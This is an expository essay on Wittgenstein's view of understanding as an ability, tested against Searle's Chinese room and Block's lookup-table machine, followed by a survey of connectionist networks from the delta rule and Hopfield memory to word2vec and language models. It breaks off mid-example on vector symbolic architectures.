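The objector replies that I surely know which series I mean without checking what I have written so far. Wittgenstein asks when I know it, and whether that is day and night or only while I am thinking of the rule. He asks the same about chess, and remarks how odd it would be if knowing the game took only as long as a single move. Pain and excitement can last all afternoon, fade or stop for a while. Anna understands the word "cat" even when she is asleep, and it would be strange to ask whether she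 has understood it continuously since Tuesday. In this respect, understanding a word is more like an ability, such as being able to swim, than like being in pain.

At remark 149, Wittgenstein objects to calling knowledge of the alphabet a state of an apparatus, perhaps the brain, that explains why a child can recite it. He says such a state should have two criteria, what the apparatus does and how it is built. A clockmaker can tell that a spring is worn because the clock loses time, or she can open the case and look. But to find out whether a child knows the alphabet, we ask her to recite it and do not look inside her.

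At 151 he turns to a case in which understanding does seem to arrive at a particular moment. A writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while B watches. Suddenly B says "Now I can go on!" Several things might have happened:

- B was trying out formulas. When A wrote 19, B tried *n*² + *n* − 1, which gives 19 when *n* is 4. It gives 29 when *n* is 5, and A's next number confirmed it.
- B noticed that the differences between the numbers are 4, 6, 8 and 10. The next difference should be 12, and the next number 41.
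- B recognised the series, as most people would recognise 1, 3, 5, 7, 9.
- B thought nothing in particular, felt that it was easy, perhaps with a quick breath, and simply continued.

None of these events is the understanding. The formula might occur to someone who remembers it from a blackboard but has no idea how to use it, and people can take a quick breath whether or not they understand. We may then look for a further process hidden behind these events. Wittgenstein asks why that process should be the understanding, even if it happened every time, and how we would know what to look for if it is hidden. The second question is less troublesome than he suggests, since a scientist could study people who understand by ordinary standards and look for what their brains have in common. The first is harder, because what she found might be a cause of understanding or something that merely accompanies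 it.

Wittgenstein answers that B is right to say "Now I can go on" because of the circumstances. B has learned algebra and used such formulas before, and people who think of the formula generally do continue the series. Wittgenstein compares B's words to a signal, rather than a description of these circumstances or a report of an experience that usually leads to success. We judge whether B gave the signal correctly by what he does next. If he then gets stuck, we may say that he was wrong, or that he could have gone on a moment ago and now can't. Which we say might depend on whether a loud noise had just distracted him.

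### The first word a pupil read

Wittgenstein compares understanding with reading, which is a simpler case. He counts reading aloud, writing from dictation and playing from a score as reading, whether or not the person understands what is written. A practised reader can read a page aloud correctly while thinking about something else. A beginner spells some words out, guesses others and may know part of the passage by heart. Yet for any one word, the same thoughts and feelings may pass through both their minds. We then want to say that the difference must lie in two different mechanisms in their brains. Wittgenstein replies that these mechanisms are only hypotheses to explain what we observe.

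In remark 157, Wittgenstein imagines people trained as reading-machines. An untrained pupil looks at a word and happens to make roughly the right sound. A visitor says that he is reading, and the teacher says that it was an accident. But the pupil keeps getting words right, and eventually the teacher says "Now he can read!" Wittgenstein asks whether the pupil read that first word after all and, if not, which word was the first he read.

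Wittgenstein says that it makes no sense to ask which word the pupil read first, unless we invent a rule such as "the first of the first fifty words in a row that he gets right". But we could say that a machine that turns marks into sounds, as a pianola does, read its first word once somebody had connected certain wires. When the teacher said that the pupil could read, he meant that the pupil's behaviour had changed, so that he now reacted to written words in certain ways.

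The example is less damaging to the idea of a mechanism than it looks. If training strengthens connections in the brain little by little, there need be no first word on that account either, just as no single walker makes a footpath across a field. What the example does bring out is that teachers don't rely on any theory of the brain when they say that a child can read. Wittgenstein considers the reply that, with more knowledge, we could look into the pupil's brain and see the moment when the reading connection was set up. He answers that if we feel sure in advance that it must be so, this shows only how convincing we find that form of explanation. (In later notes he even wondered whether anything in the brain need correspond to thinking at all.)

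Wittgenstein also tries out a definition, that to read is to derive a reproduction from an original, as we derive sounds from printed letters. A clear case is a pupil who uses a table to turn print into handwriting, looking up each letter. If the pupil always writes the letter after the one in the table, he still derives his script from the print, but by a different rule. If he also changes that rule each time according to some further rule, it becomes hard to say how this differs from writing at random. Wittgenstein compares the search for the essence of deriving to stripping an artichoke of its leaves to find the real artichoke.

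Wittgenstein accepts that inner events such as images, feelings of relief and formulas coming to mind occur, and that some of them are typical of understanding. But he concludes that we judge whether a person understands by what they can do in the right circumstances, and that no inner event settles it.

"Can" has more than one meaning here. "I can walk" may mean that I have the time, or that I have recovered from an illness. A patient who cannot move or speak may therefore still have the ability to respond to what a nurse says, though she is physically unable to use it, just as a pianist without a piano still has the ability to play.

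### Raleigh's objection

Raleigh, in a 2018 article in *Techné*, suspects that Wittgenstein confused how we judge that someone can read with what their reading depends on. People knew that glass is fragile and that salt dissolves long before anyone knew about molecules, yet molecular structure explains both facts. Similarly, a teacher who knows nothing about brains can tell that a child can read, but the child's reading may still depend on a mechanism in her brain. Scientists who study dyslexia appear to be investigating such a mechanism.

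Raleigh is also unconvinced by the demand for two criteria. We often say what a thing tends to do because we don't know how it works, as when a driver calls an engine temperamental. He admits he finds these remarks hard to interpret.

This is a good objection to remark 149. At 157, however, Wittgenstein says that the *concept* of reading is independent of the concept of a mechanism. That could be true even if nobody could read without a mechanism. Trigg and Kalish (2011), in *Explaining How the Mind Works*, develop this kind of defence by applying the distinction between constitutive and causal claims to thinking. Brain processes enable a person to think and remember, and cognitive scientists can discover what those processes are. But anyone who can use the word "thinking" already knows what thinking is, and they will not learn it from an experiment. On this view, dyslexia research shows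 what children need in order to read.

The example of glass gives this defence some support. Icicles and eggshells are fragile too, though for different structural reasons, because "fragile" just means that something breaks easily. But the word "water" works differently. Most philosophers now agree that the liquid on Putnam's distant planet is not water, however much it seems like it. If "understanding" is like "fragile", anything with the right abilities understands. If it is like "water", something could have all the abilities and still not understand, because the wrong kind of process produced them. Two famous thought experiments seem to describe such a case.

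### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to work by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, who had written programs that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story never said so. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story.

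Searle answered by imagining himself in a closed room, matching Chinese characters with the help of an English rule book. He doesn't know that the characters people send in are stories and questions, or that the ones he sends back are answers. The people outside also send in stories and questions in English, which he answers in the usual way. After some practice, his answers in both languages are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands the English stories but not a word of the Chinese ones.

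Searle used the Chinese room to attack a claim about computers, but the example also seems to threaten Wittgenstein's view. If understanding is an ability, and Searle can answer questions in Chinese, why doesn't he understand Chinese?

A follower of Wittgenstein can reply that the only thing Searle can do with Chinese is answer written notes by following the rule book. If a note in English says that his chair is on fire, he jumps up, but if the note is in Chinese, he looks up a suitable reply, hands it back and stays seated. He couldn't order a hamburger in Chinese, teach a child one of the words or tell a friend what the story was about. Searle says he knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, but of the Chinese he knows only that one squiggle follows another. That is a real difference between him and a Chinese speaker, and it shows in what each of them can do.

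According to the best-known reply in Searle's article, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the scratch paper, and the whole system does understand. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system and still understand nothing. This answer works against anyone whose only evidence of understanding was the quality of the written answers. But even after memorising the rules, the man wouldn't get up if someone told him in Chinese that his chair was on fire.

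We could add rules that connect Chinese sentences with what he sees and does, so that he gets up when he reads the warning. He still couldn't tell an English friend why he had got up. If he could do that too, and could explain each Chinese word in English, it would be hard to say what he still lacked. The trouble with this defence is that its supporters can always ask for one more ability. Something that had every relevant ability from the start would be a harder case for them.

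### Block's table of conversations

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block tried to describe one. He was discussing intelligence, in the sense of being able to think at all, but his example also applies to understanding. He considered the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. He chose the word "capacity" because a paralysed person, or someone pretending to be stupid, still has the capacity to answer well.

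Imagine a typed conversation that lasts an hour. People could type only finitely many different conversations in that time. A huge team of programmers lists all those in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and stores the list in a machine. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the person replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and types the fourth, and so on.

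The machine would respond sensibly to anything. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because if it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun beforehand. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it comes about.

Wittgenstein had described a small-scale version of this trick in remark 159, where a man memorizes a Russian sentence and recites it while looking at the printed words, to make someone believe he can read Cyrillic. Showing him a different sentence would easily expose him. Block's machine in effect stores every page, so no change of sentence would expose it.

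The table would be absurdly large. Suppose the person has only 1,000 possible remarks to choose from at each turn, and the machine stores one reply for each possible sequence of remarks. It needs 1,000 replies for the first exchange, 1 million for the second and 1 billion for the third. If there are 50 exchanges in an hour, the last one alone needs 10¹⁵⁰ replies. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, and the table passes that number at the twenty-seventh exchange, just after half an hour. Block allowed 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences for each of 100 turns, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

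So nobody could build the machine. Block replies that this doesn't matter. If the claim is that intelligence *is* the capacity to answer sensibly, then even a machine that can't be built is a counterexample, provided that we can describe it without contradiction. Adding that real intelligence must avoid such an explosion of possibilities would make intelligence depend on what goes on inside, which is what Block wanted to show.

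Wittgenstein has a better answer to Block's impossible machine. At remark 142 he points out that our words are made for normal cases. Shopkeepers price cheese by weighing it, and this would lose its point if lumps of cheese often grew or shrank for no reason. In our world, nobody can answer every question sensibly without understanding a good many of them, so it is reasonable to judge understanding by what people can do. If tables like Block's were common, we might have to judge it differently, but that doesn't make our present way of judging wrong. This protects Wittgenstein's claim about how we judge understanding, but it is less help to someone who says that understanding is only the ability, because most people readily say that Block's machine understands nothing.

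*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. One might argue, for example, that a machine that only types can't do what speakers do with words, such as fetch a slab or notice that it is raining. Block had foreseen this kind of reply and argued that even what a creature sees and hears in an hour could be divided into a finite number of patterns, as a newspaper photograph is made of dots. In principle, programmers could therefore write a table for a robot that fetched slabs and came indoors when it rained.

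Block's example therefore seems to show that understanding can't be *just* a matter of what someone is able to do. A defender of the ability view could rule out the machine because its programmers supplied the answers, just as someone who copies one grandmaster's moves against another is not playing brilliant chess. This reply depends on where the answers came from, and Wittgenstein did count a person's training among the circumstances that matter. But Block points out that such a table could conceivably arise by accident, without programmers, and the machine would still only be looking up answers.

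This concession is small, because Block's argument excludes one way of producing sensible answers without requiring any particular alternative. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films that we enjoy, but whose minds work on quite different principles from ours. He thinks it would be mere prejudice to deny that they are intelligent. His argument doesn't require that either they or we have inner sentences or models. He says his machine lacks a certain "richness" in the way it processes information. He wishes he could say more about this richness, and suggests only that it may have something to do with learning and applying general principles to new problems.

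## Connectionism: what networks of simple units learn about words

Connectionists have built systems that neither look up answers, as Block's machine does, nor apply rules of logic to inner sentences, as Fodor proposed. Their networks consist of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, and what a network can do depends mostly on how strongly its units affect one another. A learning procedure sets these strengths by changing them slightly after each example. The trained network can often handle new cases, which is close to what Block thought his machine lacked.

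### Units, weights and errors

Every unit has a level of activity, usually a number between 0 and 1. Every connection has a weight, which is positive if activity in the first unit tends to switch the second one on and negative if it tends to switch it off. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the standard formula. One unit's influence on another is its activity *a* times the weight *w* of the connection, and the receiving unit adds up all the influences that reach it:

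net input = *a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + *a*₃*w*₃ + …

The unit then passes on some function of this sum. The simplest is a threshold. Suppose two units feed a third, each with a weight of 1, and the third comes on only if its net input is above 1.5. It comes on only when both others are on, so it computes "and". With a threshold of 0.5 it computes "or". The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts worked out such circuits in 1943. Later networks mostly use a smooth curve, such as 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) for a net input of *x*, which rises gradually from 0 to 1.

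To learn, a network needs a way to change its weights. The "delta rule" compares what a unit did with what it should have done:

change in weight = learning rate × (desired activity − actual activity) × activity of the sending unit

Suppose a unit should have an activity of 1 for cats and 0 for dogs. It receives input from three units, for fur, miaowing and barking, with arbitrary starting weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. For simplicity, the unit's activity equals its net input, and the learning rate is 0.1. A cat has fur and miaows, so the activity is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The error is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the rule adds 0.1 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.07 to each of the weights for fur and miaowing. The weight for barking doesn't change, because that input was 0. When a dog is presented next, the activity is 0.27 + 0.4 = 0.67. It should be 0, so the rule subtracts 0.067 from each of the weights for fur and barking.

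| | Fur | Miaowing | Barking |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| After the cat | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.4 |
| After the dog | 0.203 | 0.17 | 0.333 |

The weight for miaowing has gone up and the weight for barking has gone down. The weight for fur is almost back where it began, since cats and dogs both have fur. The unit is still inaccurate (it now gives 0.373 for the cat and 0.536 for the dog), but both outputs have moved in the right direction, and many more rounds would bring them close to 1 and 0.

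### Hidden units

Frank Rosenblatt, who studied networks of this kind around 1960, proved that such a rule eventually finds weights that do a task if any exist. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out in 1969 that for some tasks none exist. The simplest example is "one or the other but not both". Call the two weights *v* and *w* and the threshold *t*. The unit must stay off when neither input is on, so *t* can't be below 0. It must come on for either input alone, so *v* and *w* are each greater than *t*. Since *t* isn't negative, *v* + *w* is also greater than *t*, and the unit wrongly comes on when both inputs are on.

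The remedy is to put more units between the input and the output. If one of these "hidden" units computes "or" and another computes "and", the output unit can come on when the first is on and the second is off. How a network could learn this is harder to explain, because the delta rule requires a target for each unit it trains, and nobody can say what a hidden unit should have done.

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made one solution, back-propagation, famous. After the network produces an output, the procedure measures the error and works backwards. For each hidden unit, it calculates how much the total error would have changed if the unit had been slightly more active. This depends on the weights leading out of the unit and the errors at the units they lead to. The procedure then adjusts the weights leading into each hidden unit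 to reduce the error. If the network has more layers, it repeats the calculation one layer at a time.

Backpropagation is a mathematical method for reducing error, and it may not be how brains learn. Geoffrey Hinton called it "highly implausible" as a model of learning in real neurons because it uses every connection in reverse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, researchers have since found more realistic procedures with similar results. The early experiments are therefore better evidence of what networks can learn than of how children learn it.

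### Patterns instead of symbols

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call a scheme "local" if it uses one unit for each thing it represents. This is the obvious scheme, and it resembles the *Tractatus*, where each object has its own name. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units stands for the thing, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Ten on-off units can represent ten things locally, but they can form 1,024 different patterns.

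More important, similar things can have similar patterns:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Unit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | on | on | off | on | off | off |
| Dog | on | on | off | off | on | off |
| Van | off | off | on | off | on | on |

Suppose the network learns that cats sometimes need a vet, and that this adds 0.3 to the weight from each active unit to a unit for "needs a vet". The cat pattern now gives that unit an input of 0.9. The dog pattern gives it 0.6, although the network was taught nothing about dogs, and the van pattern gives it 0. The printed words "cat", "dog" and "van" wouldn't support this generalization, because words with similar meanings mostly look different.

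Unit 5 is on for dogs and vans, which have nothing obvious in common. It doesn't have to stand for anything, any more than the letter "t" stands for something that cats and tables share. A single unit sometimes matches a feature that people have a word for, but the network can work just as well if no unit does.

### A memory that no unit holds

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, gave the clearest demonstration of what a group of units can do together. Hopfield, a physicist, had in mind systems like magnets, where a stable overall pattern arises from huge numbers of atoms affecting their neighbours. He wondered whether memory might arise similarly. In his example, someone who remembers only "Wannier, 1941" should be able to recover the full reference to an article by Kramers and Wannier, preferably even after misspelling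 the name.

In Hopfield's network, every unit connects to every other. To store a pattern, he added 1 to the weight between two units if they had the same state in that pattern, and subtracted 1 if they had different states. He stored each further pattern by applying the same rule to the same weights. To recall a pattern, he put the network in some starting state and let it run. The units update one at a time, in random order, and each switches on if its net input is above 0 and off if it is below.

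Suppose a network of five units stores the single pattern on, on, on, off, off. If only the first two units start on, the third gets +1 from each of them and switches on. The fourth and fifth get −1 from each and stay off. The network has recovered the whole pattern from part of it.

Hopfield also showed why such a network settles. He defined a quantity *E*, by analogy with energy, that is lower the better the active units fit the weights between them. A unit switches on only if the active units on balance push it on, and off only if they push it off. Either change lowers *E*. Since *E* can't fall for ever, the network must come to rest, like a ball rolling to the bottom of the nearest valley. Ideally, each stored pattern is the bottom of one valley.

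When a simulated network of 100 units stored five random patterns, the patterns were almost always stable. When it stored fifteen, about half ended up with fewer than five wrong units, and the rest turned into something quite different. In a network of 30 units with five stored patterns, a starting state that differed from the nearest pattern in up to five units led to that pattern more than 90 per cent of the time. But about one in ten random starting states led to a stable pattern that Hopfield had not stored and that had no obvious meaning.

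No single unit or connection holds the Wannier reference, because every weight is a sum over all the patterns. This is why Hopfield called the memory collective. However, his patterns were random strings, and he calculated the weights from a formula. To learn something about words, a network has to find suitable patterns itself.

### Two families

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, used two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people each. With twelve relationships, such as father, aunt and nephew, the trees yielded 104 facts like "Colin has aunt Jennifer". The network received a person and a relationship and had to switch on the output unit for everyone who fitted. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input made Colin no more similar to his sister Charlotte than to an Italian grandfather. But the signal for each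 person had to pass through a layer of only six hidden units, where the network could form its own patterns.

Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts, going through them 1,500 times, and tested it on the other four. He did this twice, starting from different random weights, and the network got all four right in one run and three in the other. The test was very small, but simple association would probably have failed it, because the right answer had never occurred in training with that person and relationship, while other answers had occurred with that person.

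One of the six hidden units came to separate the English from the Italians. The activity of another was high, medium or low depending on a person's generation, and a third picked out a branch of the family. The only information the network had about generations was what the facts implied. None of the six units encoded a person's sex, probably because the relationship already determines whether the answer is a man or a woman. Most of the units responded the same way to an English person and to the Italian in the same position, so what the network learned about one family also applied to the other.

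Hinton pointed out that we can describe a unit simply by listing the people for whom it is active. Saying instead that the second unit *means* "generation" raises what he called "awkward questions" about whether a network understands what "old" means. A unit was useful because its list helped to express regularities in the facts.

### "Goed" and "jumped"

The most disputed early network dealt with the English past tense. Children first learn to use a few common forms, such as "went" and "came", correctly. Later, many start to say "goed" and "comed", and add "-ed" to invented verbs. A child who is told that a man is "ricking" will say that yesterday he "ricked". Eventually the children go back to "went" and "came". Psychologists took the middle stage as proof that children had acquired a rule, since nobody had taught them to say "goed".

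Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), offered another explanation. They compared the past tense with a honeycomb, whose regular shape comes from balls of wax pressing on one another. A rule describes the honeycomb, but the rule isn't stated anywhere in the bees or the wax.

Their network had 460 input units for the sound of a verb and 460 output units for the sound of its past tense, with no hidden units. Each unit stood for a combination of three features of neighbouring sounds. The researchers trained it ten times on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. Then they added 410 less common verbs, of which 334 were regular, and trained it another 190 times on all 420. Finally, they tested it on 86 verbs that were not in its training set.

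The network did well on the first ten verbs. Once training included the new verbs, its performance on the irregular ones dropped, and for about twenty rounds forms like "comed" were stronger than the correct ones. It then slowly recovered. The delta rule explains both the drop and the recovery. Every regular verb shifts the weights towards adding "-ed", and at first this outweighs the effect of the few irregular verbs that use the same weights. Once the regular verbs are nearly right, their errors are too small to change the weights much, so the remaining errors on the irregular verbs can shift them.

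On the 86 new verbs, the network got more than 90 per cent of the sound features right. It produced "wept" for "weep" and "clung" for "cling", but also "weeped" and "clinged". For six regular verbs, including "jump", "pump" and "warm", it produced no clear output, and it added the past-tense ending twice to a few others.

These failures are serious. Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), praised the model's exact predictions but rejected nearly all the claims made for it. They argued that it could not represent some words, could learn rules that no human language has, did not master the past tense, and explained children's errors wrongly. A child with a rule that adds "-ed" to any verb has no trouble with "jump", however unfamiliar its sound. The network began to produce "comed" in large part because the researchers switched suddenly from training it on mostly irregular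 verbs to mostly regular ones. Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that their schedule exaggerated this change, but pointed out that young children's vocabularies do grow explosively at some stage.

Steven Pinker and his colleagues came to favour two mechanisms, a rule for regular verbs and a memory for irregular ones. According to McClelland and Patterson's *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, this predicts that children should acquire the regular ending suddenly and apply it whatever a verb sounds like or means, and that brain damage should be able to destroy the rule while sparing the memory. Connectionists predict the opposite in each case. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), looking back after 25 years, thought it unclear who had won, although by then many language researchers had adopted the network's main ideas. The original model showed that "goed" is weaker evidence for a rule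 than psychologists had supposed, since a system without rules can make the same mistake, but it did not show that children have no rules.

### Nouns, verbs and zogs

Rumelhart and McClelland had chosen the sound features themselves and supplied the right answer every time. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, used next-word prediction, which needs no teacher because the right answer is whatever word comes next.

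Predicting a word requires some memory of the words before it. Jeffrey Elman gave a network this memory by copying the activity of its hidden units after each word and feeding it back with the next word. He had a program write 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 words. He joined them into one unbroken sequence and put it through the network six times. Each word had its own input unit, so the coding made "cat" no more similar to "dog" than to "smash".

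Elman's network learned roughly how likely each word was to come next. No network could predict the exact word every time, since "woman smash" may be followed by "plate" or "glass". Elman then recorded the patterns on the network's 150 hidden units, averaged them for each word, and grouped the words whose patterns were most alike. The nouns fell into one large group and the verbs into another. Among the nouns, living things separated from lifeless ones, and people from animals. Food and breakable things also formed groups. The verbs divided according to whether they always, sometimes or never took an object.

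Nobody had labelled any word as a noun, but Elman's program had used classes such as "human" and "food" to generate the sentences, so the patterns of words already reflected those classes. Real speech is much messier. In *Order matters*, Huebner and Willits later trained a network of the same type on five million words that adults had said to children.

Elman also tested the network on a new word by replacing "man" with "zog" in all the sentences and running them through without further training. The pattern for "zog" had the same position among the patterns for other words as the pattern for "man" had had. Since the network had never been trained on "zog", this position must have been due to the words that came before it. Someone who hears that a dragon ate a zog can similarly guess what kind of thing a zog is.

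The pattern for a word also varied with its context. No two occurrences of "boy" gave exactly the same pattern, but the patterns for "boy" were all more like one another than like any pattern for "girl". Elman therefore thought it wrong to call these patterns representations of words in the usual sense, and Elman (2009) later argued that people can know about words without having a mental dictionary. He also acknowledged that the network had no contact with the things its words named, such as plates, and quoted James McClelland's joke that it was like learning a language from the radio.

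### The company a word keeps

Linguists had suggested in the 1950s that one can learn a great deal about a word from its neighbours. The American Zellig Harris argued that the more two words differ in meaning, the more their surroundings tend to differ. In 1957 the British linguist J. R. Firth wrote, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." We can turn this idea into arithmetic by counting neighbours. Suppose that in some texts "cat" occurs near "feed" 8 times, near "stroke" 6 times and near "park" never, which gives the list (8, 6, 0). If the same counts are (7, 5, 1) for "dog" and (0, 1, 9) for "car", we can treat the lists as directions in space and measure the angle between them. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. It is 0.99 for "cat" and "dog" and 0.07 for "cat" and "car".

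A list like this, with a number for every possible neighbour, would be very long. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google published word2vec, a method that trains a small network to predict a word's neighbours, or the word from its neighbours, and uses the weights it learns as the word's "vector". A few hundred numbers are enough for each vector. Directions in this space matter as well as distances. Subtracting the vector for "France" from the vector for "Paris" and adding the one for "Italy" gives a point whose nearest word, apart from those three, is "Rome". Ines Skelac and Andrej Jandrić have compared word2vec with Wittgenstein's idea that meaning is use. One clear limit of the method is that "hot" and "cold" end up close together, though they are opposites, because they appear near many of the same words. Another is that "bank" has only one vector for both money and rivers.

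Today's language models remove the second of these limits by returning to Elman's task. They too learn by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. Each word starts as a vector, which many layers of units then alter based on the words before it, so "bank" gets a different pattern in a sentence about mortgages than in one about fishing. The output is a probability for every possible next word. Backpropagation adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. Developers then train the models further, for example on people's ratings of their answers. The main differences from Elman's network are that these models are vastly bigger and can draw on earlier words directly, instead of compressing them all into one running memory. Experiments on their hidden units are needed to find out whether they also form models of the world.

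### Meaning as a place, understanding as settling

On the connectionist view, the meaning of a word is roughly its place in a learned space of similarities. "Cat" means what it does because its patterns lie close to those for "dog", further from "plate" and a long way from "smash", and because the network treats nearby patterns alike. The place is not quite fixed. Garrison Cottrell, in the Center for Research in Language's *CRL Newsletter* (1987), considers the sentence "Billy picked up the truck". Most readers imagine a small plastic truck, but if Superman picks it up, the truck is full size, and if Tommy lugs it up a hill, it is something in between. Cottrell thought that a list of rules for when and how to shrink things might become unwieldy. If the meaning is a pattern of many small features, the other words in the sentence can shift it by degrees. (Paul Smolensky's example of coffee,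 whose pattern depends on what the coffee is in, makes a similar point.)

On this view, understanding is settling into the right pattern. Cottrell describes a network by David Rumelhart and colleagues with forty units for things such as walls, a bathtub, a stove or a large room. Its weights came from what people said they would expect to find together. Switching on "desk" also turns on the units for the rest of a typical office. When both "bed" and "sofa" are switched on, which seldom go together, the network settles on a large, fancy bedroom with a fireplace, a room nobody had described to it. In the same way, a person who hears a few words may fill in a whole situation without drawing the conclusions one by one.

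Frege's worry about private ideas applies to networks too. Two networks that start from different random weights may represent "cat" with completely different patterns. A connectionist can answer that we should compare the distances between patterns. On this view, two networks agree about "cat" if both place it near "dog" and far from "van". This standard is better than Locke's because anyone with access to the networks can measure the distances. But it leaves open how closely the distances must match, and distances alone don't determine what any pattern stands for. Hinton's network would have learned the same patterns if his 104 facts had been about racehorses instead of people.

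Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn also objected that similarity cannot explain how people combine words into sentences. Even if that objection fails, the experiments mainly support a causal claim, that learning of this kind could give a speaker some of the abilities needed to use words. The claim that meaning *consists in* a place among similar patterns is stronger. A follower of Wittgenstein could accept every result and say that the patterns only record how people use the words.

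Settling into a pattern is also not enough for understanding, since a Hopfield network sometimes settles into nonsense. The pattern has to be the right one, and the usual test is whether the network handles new cases correctly. The result is seldom a simple yes or no. For example, the past-tense network correctly produced "wept" from "weep" but produced nothing for "jump".

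## Does connectionism support the later Wittgenstein?

Some writers think that networks which learn without rules or definitions show that the *Investigations* was right and the *Tractatus* wrong. This is a much stronger claim than that a follower of Wittgenstein could accept what connectionists have found.

### The Tractatus as a research programme

*Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), by the Berkeley philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer there, makes the boldest case that connectionism supports the later Wittgenstein. It describes the early history of artificial intelligence as a contest between two ideas. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that minds and computers both work by manipulating symbols according to formal rules, and that nothing could be intelligent without doing so. Frank Rosenblatt doubted that anyone could write down what intelligent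 behaviour consists of, so he wanted to build a network that could learn it.

The Dreyfus brothers thought Newell and Simon had turned the *Tractatus* into an empirical claim. If the world consists of independent facts, and the facts consist of simple objects, then a machine needs primitive symbols that mirror the objects and their relations. Hubert Dreyfus later wrote that these researchers were turning rationalist philosophy into a research programme without realising it. They began in the 1950s, just as Wittgenstein's attack on the same ideas appeared in the *Investigations*.

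At first the programme did well with logic proofs and puzzles. Around 1970 Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, a program that obeyed typed commands about a simulated world of toy blocks. Researchers hoped to join many such small worlds, but from the mid-1970s they were stuck on how to give programs common sense. Marvin Minsky had expected this to take a few hundred thousand facts, but within five years he was calling the problem one of the hardest science had ever taken on.

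The Dreyfuses suspected that common sense doesn't consist of facts at all. A child who plays with water and sand for years may learn how they typically behave and how to respond, without having any theory of liquids and solids. The brothers predicted that if layered networks fulfilled their promise, researchers would have to give up the belief that intelligent behaviour requires a mind to "mirror the world with a formal theory".

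This history is somewhat oversimplified. Newell and Simon traced their own hypothesis to Frege, Russell and Whitehead, and the *Tractatus* does not explain how to produce intelligent behaviour. Commentators also disagree about whether it places pictures in the mind. The prediction also has a gap, because a successful network might have learned a theory of its subject even if nobody programmed one into it.

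Dreyfus and Dreyfus had a partial answer, based on Hinton's network for family trees. Hinton had found hidden units that roughly tracked nationality and generation. But the brothers report that, from some starting weights, the network seems to learn the same facts without obviously using such features. Teaching the network one more fact may also change which inputs switch on a given unit, so it is hard to regard a list of those inputs as part of a theory of families. This is a fair point about a very small network, but we need experiments on much larger ones to find out whether they learn models of the world.

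### Coffee in a cup, a can and a tree

In *Wittgenstein and Connectionism* (1993), Stephen Mills found "an impressively large number of similarities" between the later Wittgenstein and connectionism on how people master a language. He thought the two complemented each other, because Wittgenstein describes how people use words and connectionism explains how they are able to. His main example, taken from Paul Smolensky, was how a connectionist network represents coffee.

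Smolensky asked which part of a network's pattern for a cup of coffee belongs to the coffee. His method was to subtract the pattern for an empty cup. In a simplified version, a cup of coffee switches on units for porcelain, a handle, hot liquid, brown colour and a burnt smell. An empty cup switches on only porcelain and a handle, which leaves hot liquid, brown colour and a burnt smell. We can do the same with a can of roasted beans and with a coffee tree:

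| Feature | Coffee in a cup | Coffee in a can | Coffee on a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot liquid | on | off | off |
| Brown colour | on | on | off |
| Burnt smell | on | on | off |
| Hard beans | off | on | on |
| Red fruit | off | off | on |

The cup and the can share two features, and the can and the tree share one, but the cup and the tree share none. No feature is active in every column. Smolensky called this a family resemblance, borrowing Wittgenstein's term for the overlapping similarities among games.

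The coffee example shows how a system could respond suitably to coffee in all three places without storing a definition of it. The example isn't ideal, because everything we call coffee comes from the same kind of plant, so the uses of the word may share a feature that the patterns lack.

Connectionism also helps answer the objection that resemblance alone can't explain why we call chess a game. Training sets a network's weights so that some similarities have a large effect on the output and others have almost none. This would explain why a speaker who has learned "game" applies it to chess, but not why she is right to. To explain that, Wittgenstein would point to what other speakers accept and correct.

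Current language models have the same kind of variable patterns on a far larger scale. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics*, report that a word's patterns differ enough to separate its senses but remain related. They see such models as a key step towards putting into practice the idea of meaning through use.

### Networks that go on without a stated rule

More recent defenders of the kinship have rebuilt Mills's case with networks that Ross Gayler named "vector symbolic architectures". These represent each item by a long list of numbers, typically ten thousand of them, each chosen at random to be +1 or −1. To tie two items together, the network multiplies their lists place by place. With lists of only four numbers, it might work like this:

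- COLOUR is (+1, −1, +1, −1) and BROWN is (+1, +1, −1, −1).
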